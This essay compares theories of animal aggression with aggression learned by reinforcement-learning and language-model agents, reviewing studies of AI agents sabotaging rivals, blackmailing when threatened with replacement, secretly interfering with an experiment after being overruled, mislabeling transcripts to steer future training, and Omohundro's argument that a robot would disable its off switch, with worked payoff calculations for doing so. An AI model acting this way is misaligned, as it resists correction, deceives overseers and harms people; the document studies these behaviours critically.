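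Males that use alternative tactics provide a test of the aggressive drive that Lorenz did not use. A satellite toad or a sneaking beetle may go for long periods without a serious fight. If an aggressive urge builds up in every male, these males should be among the readiest to attack, increasingly so as the season goes on. Lorenz's defenders could reply that the urge is weaker in such males, but they would have to measure it before the season starts. Researchers could mark satellites, present each with the same small rival early and late in the season, and allow for changes in body condition. If males follow a conditional rule instead, a satellite should attack when he meets a male he can beat, however recently he last fought.

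## Aggression learned by agents trained in simulated games

Researchers know what they built into an artificial agent, whereas they have to infer an animal's urges from its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent begins by acting at random, and a training program makes the actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. The standard method doesn't include an urge to fight, so an agent that learns to attack does so because attacking tended to bring more reward.

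The reward need not follow at once. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, the program updates the estimate for the action the agent has just taken:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *r* the immediate reward, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and the estimate for firing at a rival is 2. The shot earns no reward but removes the rival. If the best next action has an estimate of 3, the estimate for firing rises from 2 to 2.097. Over many such steps, the agent can come to prefer firing even though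 no shot earns a point.

### Fighting over apples

The first clear result of this kind came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam. Two hits remove a rival from the game for a fixed time but don't directly change either agent's score.

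The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a rival stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured aggressiveness as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or rivals stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the cost of conflict, but the agent that fires benefits from a longer removal. If a rival's absence brings *g* extra apples per step, removing it for *N* steps is worth *g*(1 − γ^*N*)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that is about 22*g* for 25 steps and 63*g* for 100 steps. With γ at 0.9, it is about 9*g* and 10*g*, so an agent that discounts the future steeply gains little from a longer removal.

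This fits another of their results, that agents became more aggressive when they gave later rewards more weight. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, an agent gained no extra apples from a rival's absence, and even the agents that gave later rewards the most weight did not learn to attack.

Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. An agent that rarely fires may therefore not have learned to aim well.

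### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in an orchard that they could permanently deplete. A missing apple had a 10% chance per step of growing back if more than four others remained nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remained, and none if there were no others. Hitting another agent removed it for 25 steps but earned no direct reward.

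At first the agents learned not to fire, since apples were plentiful and shooting wasted time. After about 900 episodes they harvested so efficiently that they stripped the orchard, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Agents then began shooting rivals when apples were very scarce and, as training continued, also when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered because agents out of the game could not pick apples, which gave the trees time to regrow.

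After 3,000 episodes, an agent collected more with a policy that included firing than with one that did not, no matter how many of the others fired. These payoffs therefore would not maintain both tactics. The group as a whole would have collected the most if seven of the twelve agents had never fired.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It kept the others out of part of the orchard, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did. It resembled a territorial male surrounded by males without territories, but the researchers had decided which agent could fire. The other eleven had no way to fight, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent chooses between tactics.

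### Training among aggressors

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced more than 80 tests of how trained agents perform alongside unfamiliar ones. In one game, nine agents start in separate rooms and earn points by claiming territory. A hit removes an agent for the rest of the episode and frees all its territory.

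The researchers created opponents for this game by training some agents with ordinary rewards alongside others rewarded for destructive shooting. The agents with ordinary rewards also became "fairly aggressive", although they still mainly claimed territory. This is probably because fights leave empty land to seize, so invasion earns more reward when neighbours are aggressive. The researchers do not report firing rates or compare these agents with similar ones trained among peaceful neighbours, so the size of the effect is unknown.

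Agents trained with a standard algorithm called A3C averaged 236 points among their usual companions, but when one of them joined eight of the aggressors, it averaged only 27. An agent trained with those aggressors averaged 273, so a high score was possible in that setting, but the newcomers had not learned how to get one in their earlier training.

### Learning from payoffs and carrying a rule

An agent has a conditional policy only if, without further training, it fires more in one situation than in another. Suppose one agent trains only where apples are scarce and fires 30 times per episode, while another trains only where they are plentiful and fires twice. The agents have clearly learned different behavior because the payoffs differed, but the first might still fire 30 times per episode where apples are plentiful, because it never trained there.

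Training corresponds to natural selection here, so the two agents resemble two populations that evolved under different conditions. Moczek and colleagues' American and Australian dung beetles kept different thresholds for growing horns in the same laboratory, but within each population a male's food still affected whether he grew them. Researchers can compare agents as populations by putting separately trained agents in the same setting, and can test for a conditional rule by putting one agent in several settings.

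The Gathering experiment used a separate pair of agents for each setting, so it shows that learning is sensitive to payoffs. Leibo and colleagues later matched agents from rich and poor settings against each other, which could have revealed whether aggressive agents fired less, but they reported points rather than shots. The agents had no memory and acted only on the current image, which does not show how fast apples grow back. They could still have followed a rule such as "fire when few apples are in view", but nobody measured this.

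The lack of memory also rules out a drive that builds up over time. Once training stops, a Gathering agent cannot become more likely to fire just because time has passed since its last shot, unless something in the image shows how long it has been.

Perolat and colleagues come closer to showing a conditional policy, because every agent met both plenty and scarcity within the same training. They report that agents at first fired only when apples were scarce, which suggests such a policy. However, they did not measure how firing varied with the number of apples nearby, and agents later began firing in richer conditions because what they had learned had changed. Researchers could distinguish a conditional policy from this change in learning by stopping the training at several points and recording how many apples surrounded each shot.

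Melting Pot includes a hawk–dove game in which eight agents collect tokens that commit them to fighting (hawk) or yielding (dove) at their next encounter. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 points and the dove earns 2. Two doves earn 3 each, and two hawks earn nothing. A single A3C agent among seven doves averaged 70 points, while an agent trained for that test averaged 99. Five A3C agents that shared a game with three hawks averaged 11.9, while specially trained agents averaged 14.1. These scores are consistent with a policy that adjusts to its opponents, but a committed hawk would also do well among doves. The researchers did not report how often the agents chose each tactic.

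Some of the opponents Leibo and colleagues created for this game seem to have learned a conditional rule. After training with ordinary rewards among agents that mostly played hawk or mostly played dove, they sought out rivals that were collecting dove tokens and played hawk against them. A rival can exploit them by appearing to choose dove and then playing hawk, so they evidently respond to what they see. Leibo and colleagues describe this behaviour but do not measure it.

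### What later studies add

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have trained one policy across a range of strengths or food supplies and then measured its aggression on both sides of a predicted switch in tactics, though the literature is large and one may exist. Several recent studies include part of this design.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) reports that simulated agents attacked less often and spent more time foraging when the damage from an attack was halved. But the weaker and stronger attacks were in separate populations, and selection produced the difference in behavior. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents that start out alike settle into fixed roles, one aggressive and the other cautious, that don't depend on either agent's condition.

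Aggression can also result from the designer's choice of reward. The agents in *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) differ in combat strength and collect bricks for their tribe's tower. When winning a fight brought only indirect benefits, most agents did better by fetching bricks, and fights were rare. The author therefore rewarded winners directly. Agents in the final version still learn to fight, but their fighting doesn't show that competition for bricks is enough to produce aggression.

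*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest recent experiment. Six agents met in random pairs, and each chose hawk or dove after seeing only its opponent's identity number. Two doves got nothing, a hawk facing a dove got 5 while the dove lost 2, and two hawks lost 10 each. If an opponent plays hawk with probability *p*, playing hawk yields 5 − 15*p* on average and playing dove yields −2*p*, so hawk is the better choice when *p* is below 5/13, or about 38%.

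In most populations, the top agent learned to play hawk against everyone and the bottom agent learned to play dove against everyone. The agents in between played hawk against some opponents and dove against others, so a single policy produced both tactics. All the agents were equally strong, and chance decided who dominated whom. The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. When Rachum and colleagues trained new populations in which agents often saw the wrong identity number, the hierarchies became weaker. The agents that used both tactics had a conditional policy, but it depended on the opponent's identity rather than on the agent's chance of winning.

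*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) presents a biological model in which groups of eight simulated animals of varied fighting ability learn by reinforcement whether to be aggressive towards each opponent. Before each choice, an animal gets an imperfect impression of its strength relative to its opponent's. In most versions of the model, stronger animals tended to rank higher, with an average correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 between fighting ability and final rank. When fighting neither worsened the animals' condition nor put them at risk of death, they kept fighting and no hierarchy formed.

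The model resembles the animal case partly because Leimar and Bshary made each simulated animal's tendency to attack depend on its perceived relative strength. Evolution adjusts how strong that dependence is. Experience also matters, since animals that had ranked low in their own groups were more likely to give way when matched with new opponents of equal ability. A test of trained agents would therefore have to vary an agent's strength without changing its record of wins and losses.

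The model also lets evolution add an internal reward for acting aggressively, which Gathering agents lack. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) explains why selection might favour biased learners. Suppose five individuals repeatedly choose between two actions, and each earns one point for every other individual that chose the opposite action. If all choose at random, each averages 2 points. If one always makes the same choice while the other four learn from experience, the four come to make that choice only a third of the time, and the fixed one averages 2.67. In a hawk–dove game, a bias towards fighting could be advantageous for the same reason, because rivals learn to yield. Animals may therefore have inherited an internal reward for fighting, even if agents can learn to fight without one.

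### Testing one agent on both sides of a switch

A direct test could use a modified version of Gathering. Each agent would carry a visible bar showing its strength, and an attack would start a fight that lasts five steps and removes the loser for 25. Suppose that apples are scarce, so each agent collects 0.2 per step when both are present and 0.4 when alone. Winning then gains 5 apples, losing forfeits 5, and the fight takes up time worth 1. If *q* is the probability of winning, an attack on a rival that would not have attacked first changes the agent's total, ignoring discounting, by

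5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) − 1 = 10*q* − 6.

Attacking is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.6, the switchpoint. If apples are so plentiful that each agent collects 0.4 per step with or without a rival, winning gains nothing, so attacking is never worthwhile.

Researchers would train one agent at many strengths and with both food supplies, then stop its learning. They would test it against a rival programmed to collect apples and never attack first, and record how often the agent attacks.

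| What the agent has learned | Scarce apples, 40% chance of winning | Scarce apples, 80% chance of winning | Plentiful apples, 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack when it pays | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Attack when apples are scarce | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Attack when stronger | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Attack at a fixed rate | Same rate | Same rate | Same rate |

The first three rows are all conditional policies, but only the first follows the payoffs fully. Testing at intermediate strengths would show whether the agent's threshold lies near 0.6. Agents trained in only one of the three settings would be a useful comparison. If they attack at their usual rate in all three settings, the differences between them come from training rather than from a conditional rule.

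An agent that rarely attacks might lack skill, so researchers should first check that it can start and win fights when attacking clearly benefits it. They should also change the strength bar without changing the agent's real strength, much as Arak used a loudspeaker to imitate large and small toads. If the agent's attacks change with the bar, it is using the bar as its cue.

A hidden change in payoffs would help distinguish the effects of the learned policy from those of further learning. If fights lasted 15 steps instead of five, the lost time would be worth 3 apples and the switchpoint would rise to 0.8. An agent that has stopped learning and cannot see the change should still attack from about 0.6. If training resumes, its switchpoint should move towards 0.8.

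Researchers should repeat the whole procedure with perhaps 20 separately trained agents, because training can settle on different outcomes from similar starts. A thousand episodes with one agent, like a thousand observations of one beetle, show only how that individual behaves. Researchers should examine each agent's results before averaging them. If half the agents always attack and half never do, the average will look the same as if every agent attacked half the time.

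Researchers could then check whether they have identified the rule correctly. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) does this for agents that learned to move towards richer patches of resources. The researchers summarised the learned movements in a simple table of rules and ran new simulations in which agents followed the table. These agents still clustered, but when the researchers removed the preference for richer patches, clustering fell to about the level of random movement. In the modified Gathering game, a similar table would give the rate of attack for each combination of strength and food supply. If agents that follow the table attack as often as the trained ones in the same situations, those two cues are enough to explain the aggression. If they don't, something else is affecting it, such as a memory of earlier fights.

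## Aggression by language-model agents under scarcity and threat

The agents in Gathering learned to fire because firing led to more apples. But a language-model agent has usually been trained on descriptions of attacks before an experiment begins, because its developers first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of mostly human writing. They then train it to be helpful and avoid harm, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. To test the model, an experimenter describes a situation in words, lists the possible actions and asks it to choose.

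A language-model agent that attacks when food is scarce and shares when it is plentiful may have copied the pattern from stories in which hungry people fight, been rewarded for it in later training, or inferred from the description of its situation that attacking brings a higher payoff. A copied pattern should depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, whereas an inferred one should follow the payoffs even when the wording is unfamiliar. If later training matters most, models from different developers should respond differently to the same prompt.

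These experiments have an advantage over most work on game-trained agents because the researchers usually don't train the model further. If it attacks more in one condition than in another, it therefore has a conditional policy. An urge to fight is also unlikely to build up unseen, because the model normally carries only the text in its prompt from one decision to the next.

### Two agents without food

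In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and finding food adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take what it has. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

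In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test with an added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|
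| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but the last column makes a single instinct unlikely. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini always obeyed when the path was safe and usually refused to cross the poison, yet they never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro always risked the poison and attacked in half of its trials. Hinde's criticism of drives applies here too, because refusals and attacks should rise and fall together if one urge causes both.

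The experiment also does not show that scarcity caused the attacks, because the researchers did not repeat the two-agent test with food available. In a larger simulation with food, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, but that simulation also had many more agents and ran for much longer.

The sentence about a game changed none of the payoffs, so the fall in GPT-4o's attacks suggests that its behaviour depended on how the scene was described. The evidence is weak, however, because each condition seems to have had only six trials (every rate is a multiple of one-sixth). If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

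The prompt may also have suggested the violence. It includes the option to "attack and kill" other agents for their energy, and the reply form has a space for naming a victim. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour with milder wording, but attacking was still a listed option. This cannot fully explain the violence, because five models given the same list never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83% of trials.

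The two agents always started with equal energy, so their relative strength did not vary. Under the rules, an attacker also could not lose, and a weak agent had as much to gain from striking first as a strong one.

### Competing for jobs and computing time

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) varied scarcity directly. Five small models spent energy on all the text they generated and earned it back by answering exam questions, called jobs. In one version, each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy. When the supply was halved from 12 jobs a day to 6, the three smallest models still stayed active for all 30 days, as they had with 12. But agents picked the same job more often, 17.2 times per run instead of 12.8, and each time risked having to split the reward. With fewer jobs to choose from, this would be expected to happen more often even among agents with no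 hostility towards one another.

The researchers tested sabotage separately, with the full supply of jobs. An agent could use 10 units to make one job worthless to everybody. Only one model did so, four times, and only when agents were competing. Sabotage earned nothing and used up the agent's action for the day, which could have gone to a job worth 200 to 800 units. An agent trying to maximise its own energy should therefore almost always ignore it, so the result does not distinguish peaceful agents from agents that attack only when they gain from it.

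Some agents in the Energy Society were weaker than others because larger models spent more energy on each piece of text. But agents of different sizes were also different models, and Hansen and colleagues did not vary size to test whether weakness led to sabotage. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied scarcity more finely by having seven small models compete for one to six places. Those agents could only try for a place or hold back, so the experiment measured overcrowding rather than aggression.

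In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between 4 and 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Any agent could cancel another's job or cut its resources to zero. Across 25 scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent or warning an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did it.

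All the models faced the same shortages, so the situation alone does not explain these differences. Training probably matters, although the models differ in many other ways. The scenarios varied in budget and team size, but Paliskara and colleagues do not report whether takeovers increased as the budget tightened, and they did not vary the agents' relative strength.

It is also unclear how many of these takeovers were aggressive. Episodes with takeovers usually achieved more valuable work than other episodes of the same scenario, so some agents may have been clearing away less important jobs. In another of the study's tests, agents edited a shared food order or booking, and most episodes included at least one change that went against another user's request. But the agent that finalised the order had often not received that request, so it could harm the other user's interests without knowing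 of any conflict.

### Rivals with incompatible instructions

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes an experiment in which the instructions did not suggest sabotage. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

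With all the models, agents soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some of the Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated.

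The copies shared a policy and began with similar powers, yet in some runs one took control by force, and in others all but one gave up. Their different assignments, chance and the course of the conflict must have produced these roles, much as chance produced the hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues found among equally strong agents. Anthropic did not vary relative strength, but researchers could easily do so by giving one copy fewer permissions than its rivals and seeing whether it gives up sooner. They would also need runs with compatible tasks to measure how much of the sabotage comes from conflicting goals.

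### Models threatened with replacement

The best-known tests of this kind put a single model in conflict with people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. They varied whether the company's aims conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the model faced replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that models often acted against the company to defend their original goal, sometimes by blackmail. The tests focused on these two conditions rather than on the model's strength relative to the people opposing it.

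Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company's explanation is that the models learned from internet text portraying AI as evil and determined to preserve itself, which would make the blackmail a copied pattern.

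One of the remedies fits that explanation. Anthropic found that training on a small set of conversations, in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas, reduced the rate of such behaviour to zero. The conversations did not involve acting through a company's computer systems, and the payoffs in the test had not changed, so the training must have altered how the model responded to those payoffs. This does not prove where the original behaviour came from, because new training can suppress a behaviour whatever its source.

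A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's assessment of Haiku 4.5, the first model in the run of perfect scores. Its output during these scenarios often mentioned that it was being evaluated, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

Newer scenarios still produce conflicts between models and their supervisors. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scenario, set in a fictional AI laboratory where the model had objected to an experiment and its supervisor had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Eleven other models together interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, although many often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work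 without permission in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team.

Lynch and colleagues searched for situations in which models would misbehave and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so its rates are a poor guide to how often models interfere in general. Gemini was not clearly less likely to interfere when it suspected a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the other 8.

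Another of their experiments is a better test of a conditional policy because it changed only the stated consequences of an action, although it did not involve aggression. Models had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 attempts when the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way, compared with 3% when the other label had that consequence.

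The transcripts were the same, so the difference in answers came from the consequences. Some models also cited the effect on future training in their written reasoning as a reason for the false label. This is evidence that the models were calculating on the spot, though training probably shaped which outcome they tried to prevent. A similar test of aggression would keep the scene fixed and change only what an attack achieves.

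### Telling agents that they feel threatened

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, varied threat and counted hostile acts. They divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups and followed them for three simulated days. Some agents received repeated statements that they felt the other group threatened their safety and resources. Others received statements about threats to their values, about both kinds of threat, or about neither.

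Material threats, meaning threats to safety and resources, increased hostile acts more than threats to values did, with estimated effects of 0.33 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. Threats to values added almost nothing when material threats were already present. Hostility peaked early and then declined, although the statements continued. If hostility came from an accumulating drive, it would not be expected to decline, but three days is a short test.

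The researchers told agents what they felt instead of letting them discover a danger. This is more like injecting a toad with a stress hormone than playing it a rival's call. It shows what the model does once its prompt describes it as threatened, but not what would lead it to infer a threat on its own. The model might simply be imitating how a character who "strongly feels" threatened usually acts in fiction.

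Abdurahman and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with hostility. Strengthening it raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Like Lin and Anderson's activation of mouse neurons, this experiment identifies part of a mechanism but does not show what normally triggers it. The researchers used Mistral models because training suppresses hostility in others, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

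The study came closest to varying relative strength in runs where one group had 80% of the agents and the other 20%. The majority was more hostile in aggregate, but the difference between individual agents was not statistically clear. Agents did not know the overall sizes of the groups, so they could not have followed a rule such as "attack when your side is larger".

### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

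An agent might also become more aggressive because it is running out of time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list of verbal descriptions. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 marking the first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

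Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It crossed the battlefield nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions.

The median of 900 partly reflects accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950. Using those two scores instead lowers the median to about 790, still far above 175.

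A greater problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. They included a fight for a regime's survival and fear of a first strike, while the open-ended games were mostly about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that the effects of deadline and story cannot be fully separated in these games. Playing each story with and without a deadline would separate them.

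If the deadline caused the change, it may reflect a sensible calculation. A leader who will lose for good on turn 15 has little to gain from restraint on turn 14, just as the older frogs in Lucas and Howard's model have no later season to save energy for. Payne suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of an absolute prohibition, though nobody outside its developer can confirm this.

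The models may instead have escalated because they were role-playing. The prompts described leaders as, for example, unpredictable or willing to take risks, and some presented the opportunity as one that might not come again. Models cited these details when justifying escalation. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions in any of the 21 games, perhaps because leaders in such dramas seldom surrender. Even if role-play explains the behaviour, it could still cause harm in practice, since a deployed agent could also be given a role that encourages aggression.

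One state had better nuclear technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. However, each state also had its own leader and role in the story, so the games do not show how a model's relative strength affects its willingness to escalate.

### Varying an agent's chance of winning

None of these experiments varied an agent's strength relative to its rival while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could adapt Masumori and Ikegami's world to do this. They would tell the agent to stay alive as long as possible, give each attack a stated probability of success, *q*, and make the loser die. The rival would never attack first.

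Without food, an agent with 20 units can survive for about 20 steps by staying still. If it kills a rival with 20 units, it can last about 40. If its chance of winning is *q*, attacking gives it an average of 40*q* steps, so it should attack when *q* is above 0.5. If there is enough food for the agent to last 200 steps without fighting, and winning would extend this to 220, it should attack only when *q* is above 200/220, or about 0.91.

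An agent with a 70% chance of winning should attack when there is no food and refrain when there is plenty. With a 30% chance, it should refrain in both cases. A model that had only copied stories about starvation might attack whenever food ran out, even with a 30% chance of winning.

Researchers could then repeat the test with neutral labels in place of "attack", "kill" and "food", while leaving the probabilities and payoffs unchanged. If the model still switched near the same values of *q*, its choices would depend mainly on the payoffs. If the pattern disappeared, its earlier choices would have depended largely on the wording.

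## What a conditional explanation lets one predict about trained agents

People often argue that AI systems will not try to dominate humans because they never evolved an urge to. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American. They write that intelligence is an ability to pursue goals and doesn't supply the goals. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and intelligence helped individuals among our often violent primate ancestors to dominate others. They conclude that AI systems, which did not go through natural selection, can be intelligent without any wish to survive or rule.

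The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as attributing despots to natural selection in one species of primate, not to intelligence as such. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he still calls most scenarios of AI catastrophe preposterous. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress, March 2026). He also repeats Pinker's remark that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors.

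Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, does not create a drive for domination. Dung beetles support the comparison, but they also show why it is only partly reassuring. Horned males do most of the guarding and fighting because their size and horns help them win. If an agent needs something other agents control, intelligence could likewise make conflict worthwhile by improving its chance of winning, even without creating an urge to fight.

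The same reply applies to Zador and LeCun's example of elephants. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups, while males frequently fight because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Males are presumably no more intelligent than females, so intelligence does not explain the difference. A conditional explanation would be that males have more to gain from winning. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. But as with Gross's tree lizards, identifying a hormone does not reveal what rule sets its level.

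LeCun has recently given other reasons not to worry. Park (2026), reporting for the Korean outlet iNews24, quotes him as saying that an AI takeover is science fiction because current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also expects progress to be too gradual for a dominant system to appear suddenly. If aggression is conditional, AI's current weakness is a poor reason for confidence, because a conditional fighter stays peaceful while he is weak.

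### Two meanings of "drive"

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro makes the best-known argument on the other side in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He argues that systems with very different goals will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because doing so helps them achieve almost anything else.

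His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. He explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that an unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It also has a reason to obtain money and computing power, by theft if necessary, since nothing in its goal counts against stealing.

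An example with invented numbers shows how different this is from the accumulating urge that Lorenz described. Suppose the robot will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will soon unplug it. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. It could instead try to disable the switch, which would take as long as winning 20 games. It would win 980 games if it succeeded, but its owners would unplug it at once if it failed. If *q* is its chance of success, it would average 980*q* wins by trying, so trying is better than doing nothing only when *q* is above about 0.92.

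For a robot that calculates this way, Omohundro's "drive" is a conditional policy with a switchpoint. A weak robot leaves its off switch alone, but a strong one disables it. If the chance that someone will unplug the robot falls to 1%, doing nothing yields 990 wins, and disabling the switch isn't worth the time even if success is certain. A year without incident doesn't change the robot's choice unless it changes one of these quantities.

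Omohundro accepts that weakness can make such systems compromise. He expects one facing destruction to accept changes that preserve some of its original goals, and a very poor one to accept payment for promoting someone else's products. But his word "drives" invites confusion. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he calls these tendencies "analogous to human drives".

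Zador and LeCun could be right that AI will have no inherited urge to harm others, even if Omohundro is right that it will have a reason to. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed leaky containment and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. If so, agents can harm others merely because it helps with an assigned task, much as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. LeCun considers such incidents entirely preventable, but that is a claim about engineering and oversight, not about the absence of a drive.

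Boudry responds to Omohundro's argument by pointing out that a real chess program never resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. The program's goal covers only the current game, or even the current move, whereas Omohundro's robot plans for every game it might ever play and knows it can be unplugged. Omohundro's conclusion follows for the robot he describes, so they disagree largely about whether developers will build agents with such far-reaching goals.

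### How far designers control what pays

If an agent attacks only when it gains by attacking, its designers can keep it peaceful by removing the gain. This would not work if its aggression came from an accumulating drive, because the drive would eventually cause aggression even without a gain. Boudry recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and always remain subject to further instructions. He also suggests a clause that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

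The chess robot shows why a limited goal helps. Suppose it has only 100 games left to win instead of 1,000. Doing nothing yields 90 wins on average, and successfully disabling the switch yields 80, so the robot should leave the switch alone however strong it is. Under the same assumptions, disabling the switch can yield more wins than doing nothing only if more than 200 games remain. Designers who need an agent for a long project may not be able to limit its goal so tightly.

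The zero-reward clause works only if the agent expects it to take effect. A robot with 1,000 games at stake and a 99% chance of disabling the switch would expect 970 wins from trying. The clause must have at least about a 7% chance of applying to bring this below the 900 wins the robot gets by doing nothing. An agent strong enough to disable its switch might also be able to hide the attempt or interfere with the penalty.

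Designers can also overlook a payoff, such as the extra apples that made shooting worthwhile in Gathering. Agents did not learn to shoot where apples were plentiful enough, which is good evidence that designers can prevent aggression by changing the payoffs, provided they notice the indirect gains. A deployed agent will also meet other people's agents, whose behaviour affects what it gains from a conflict. Its designers have little control over that behaviour.

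### Peaceful while weak

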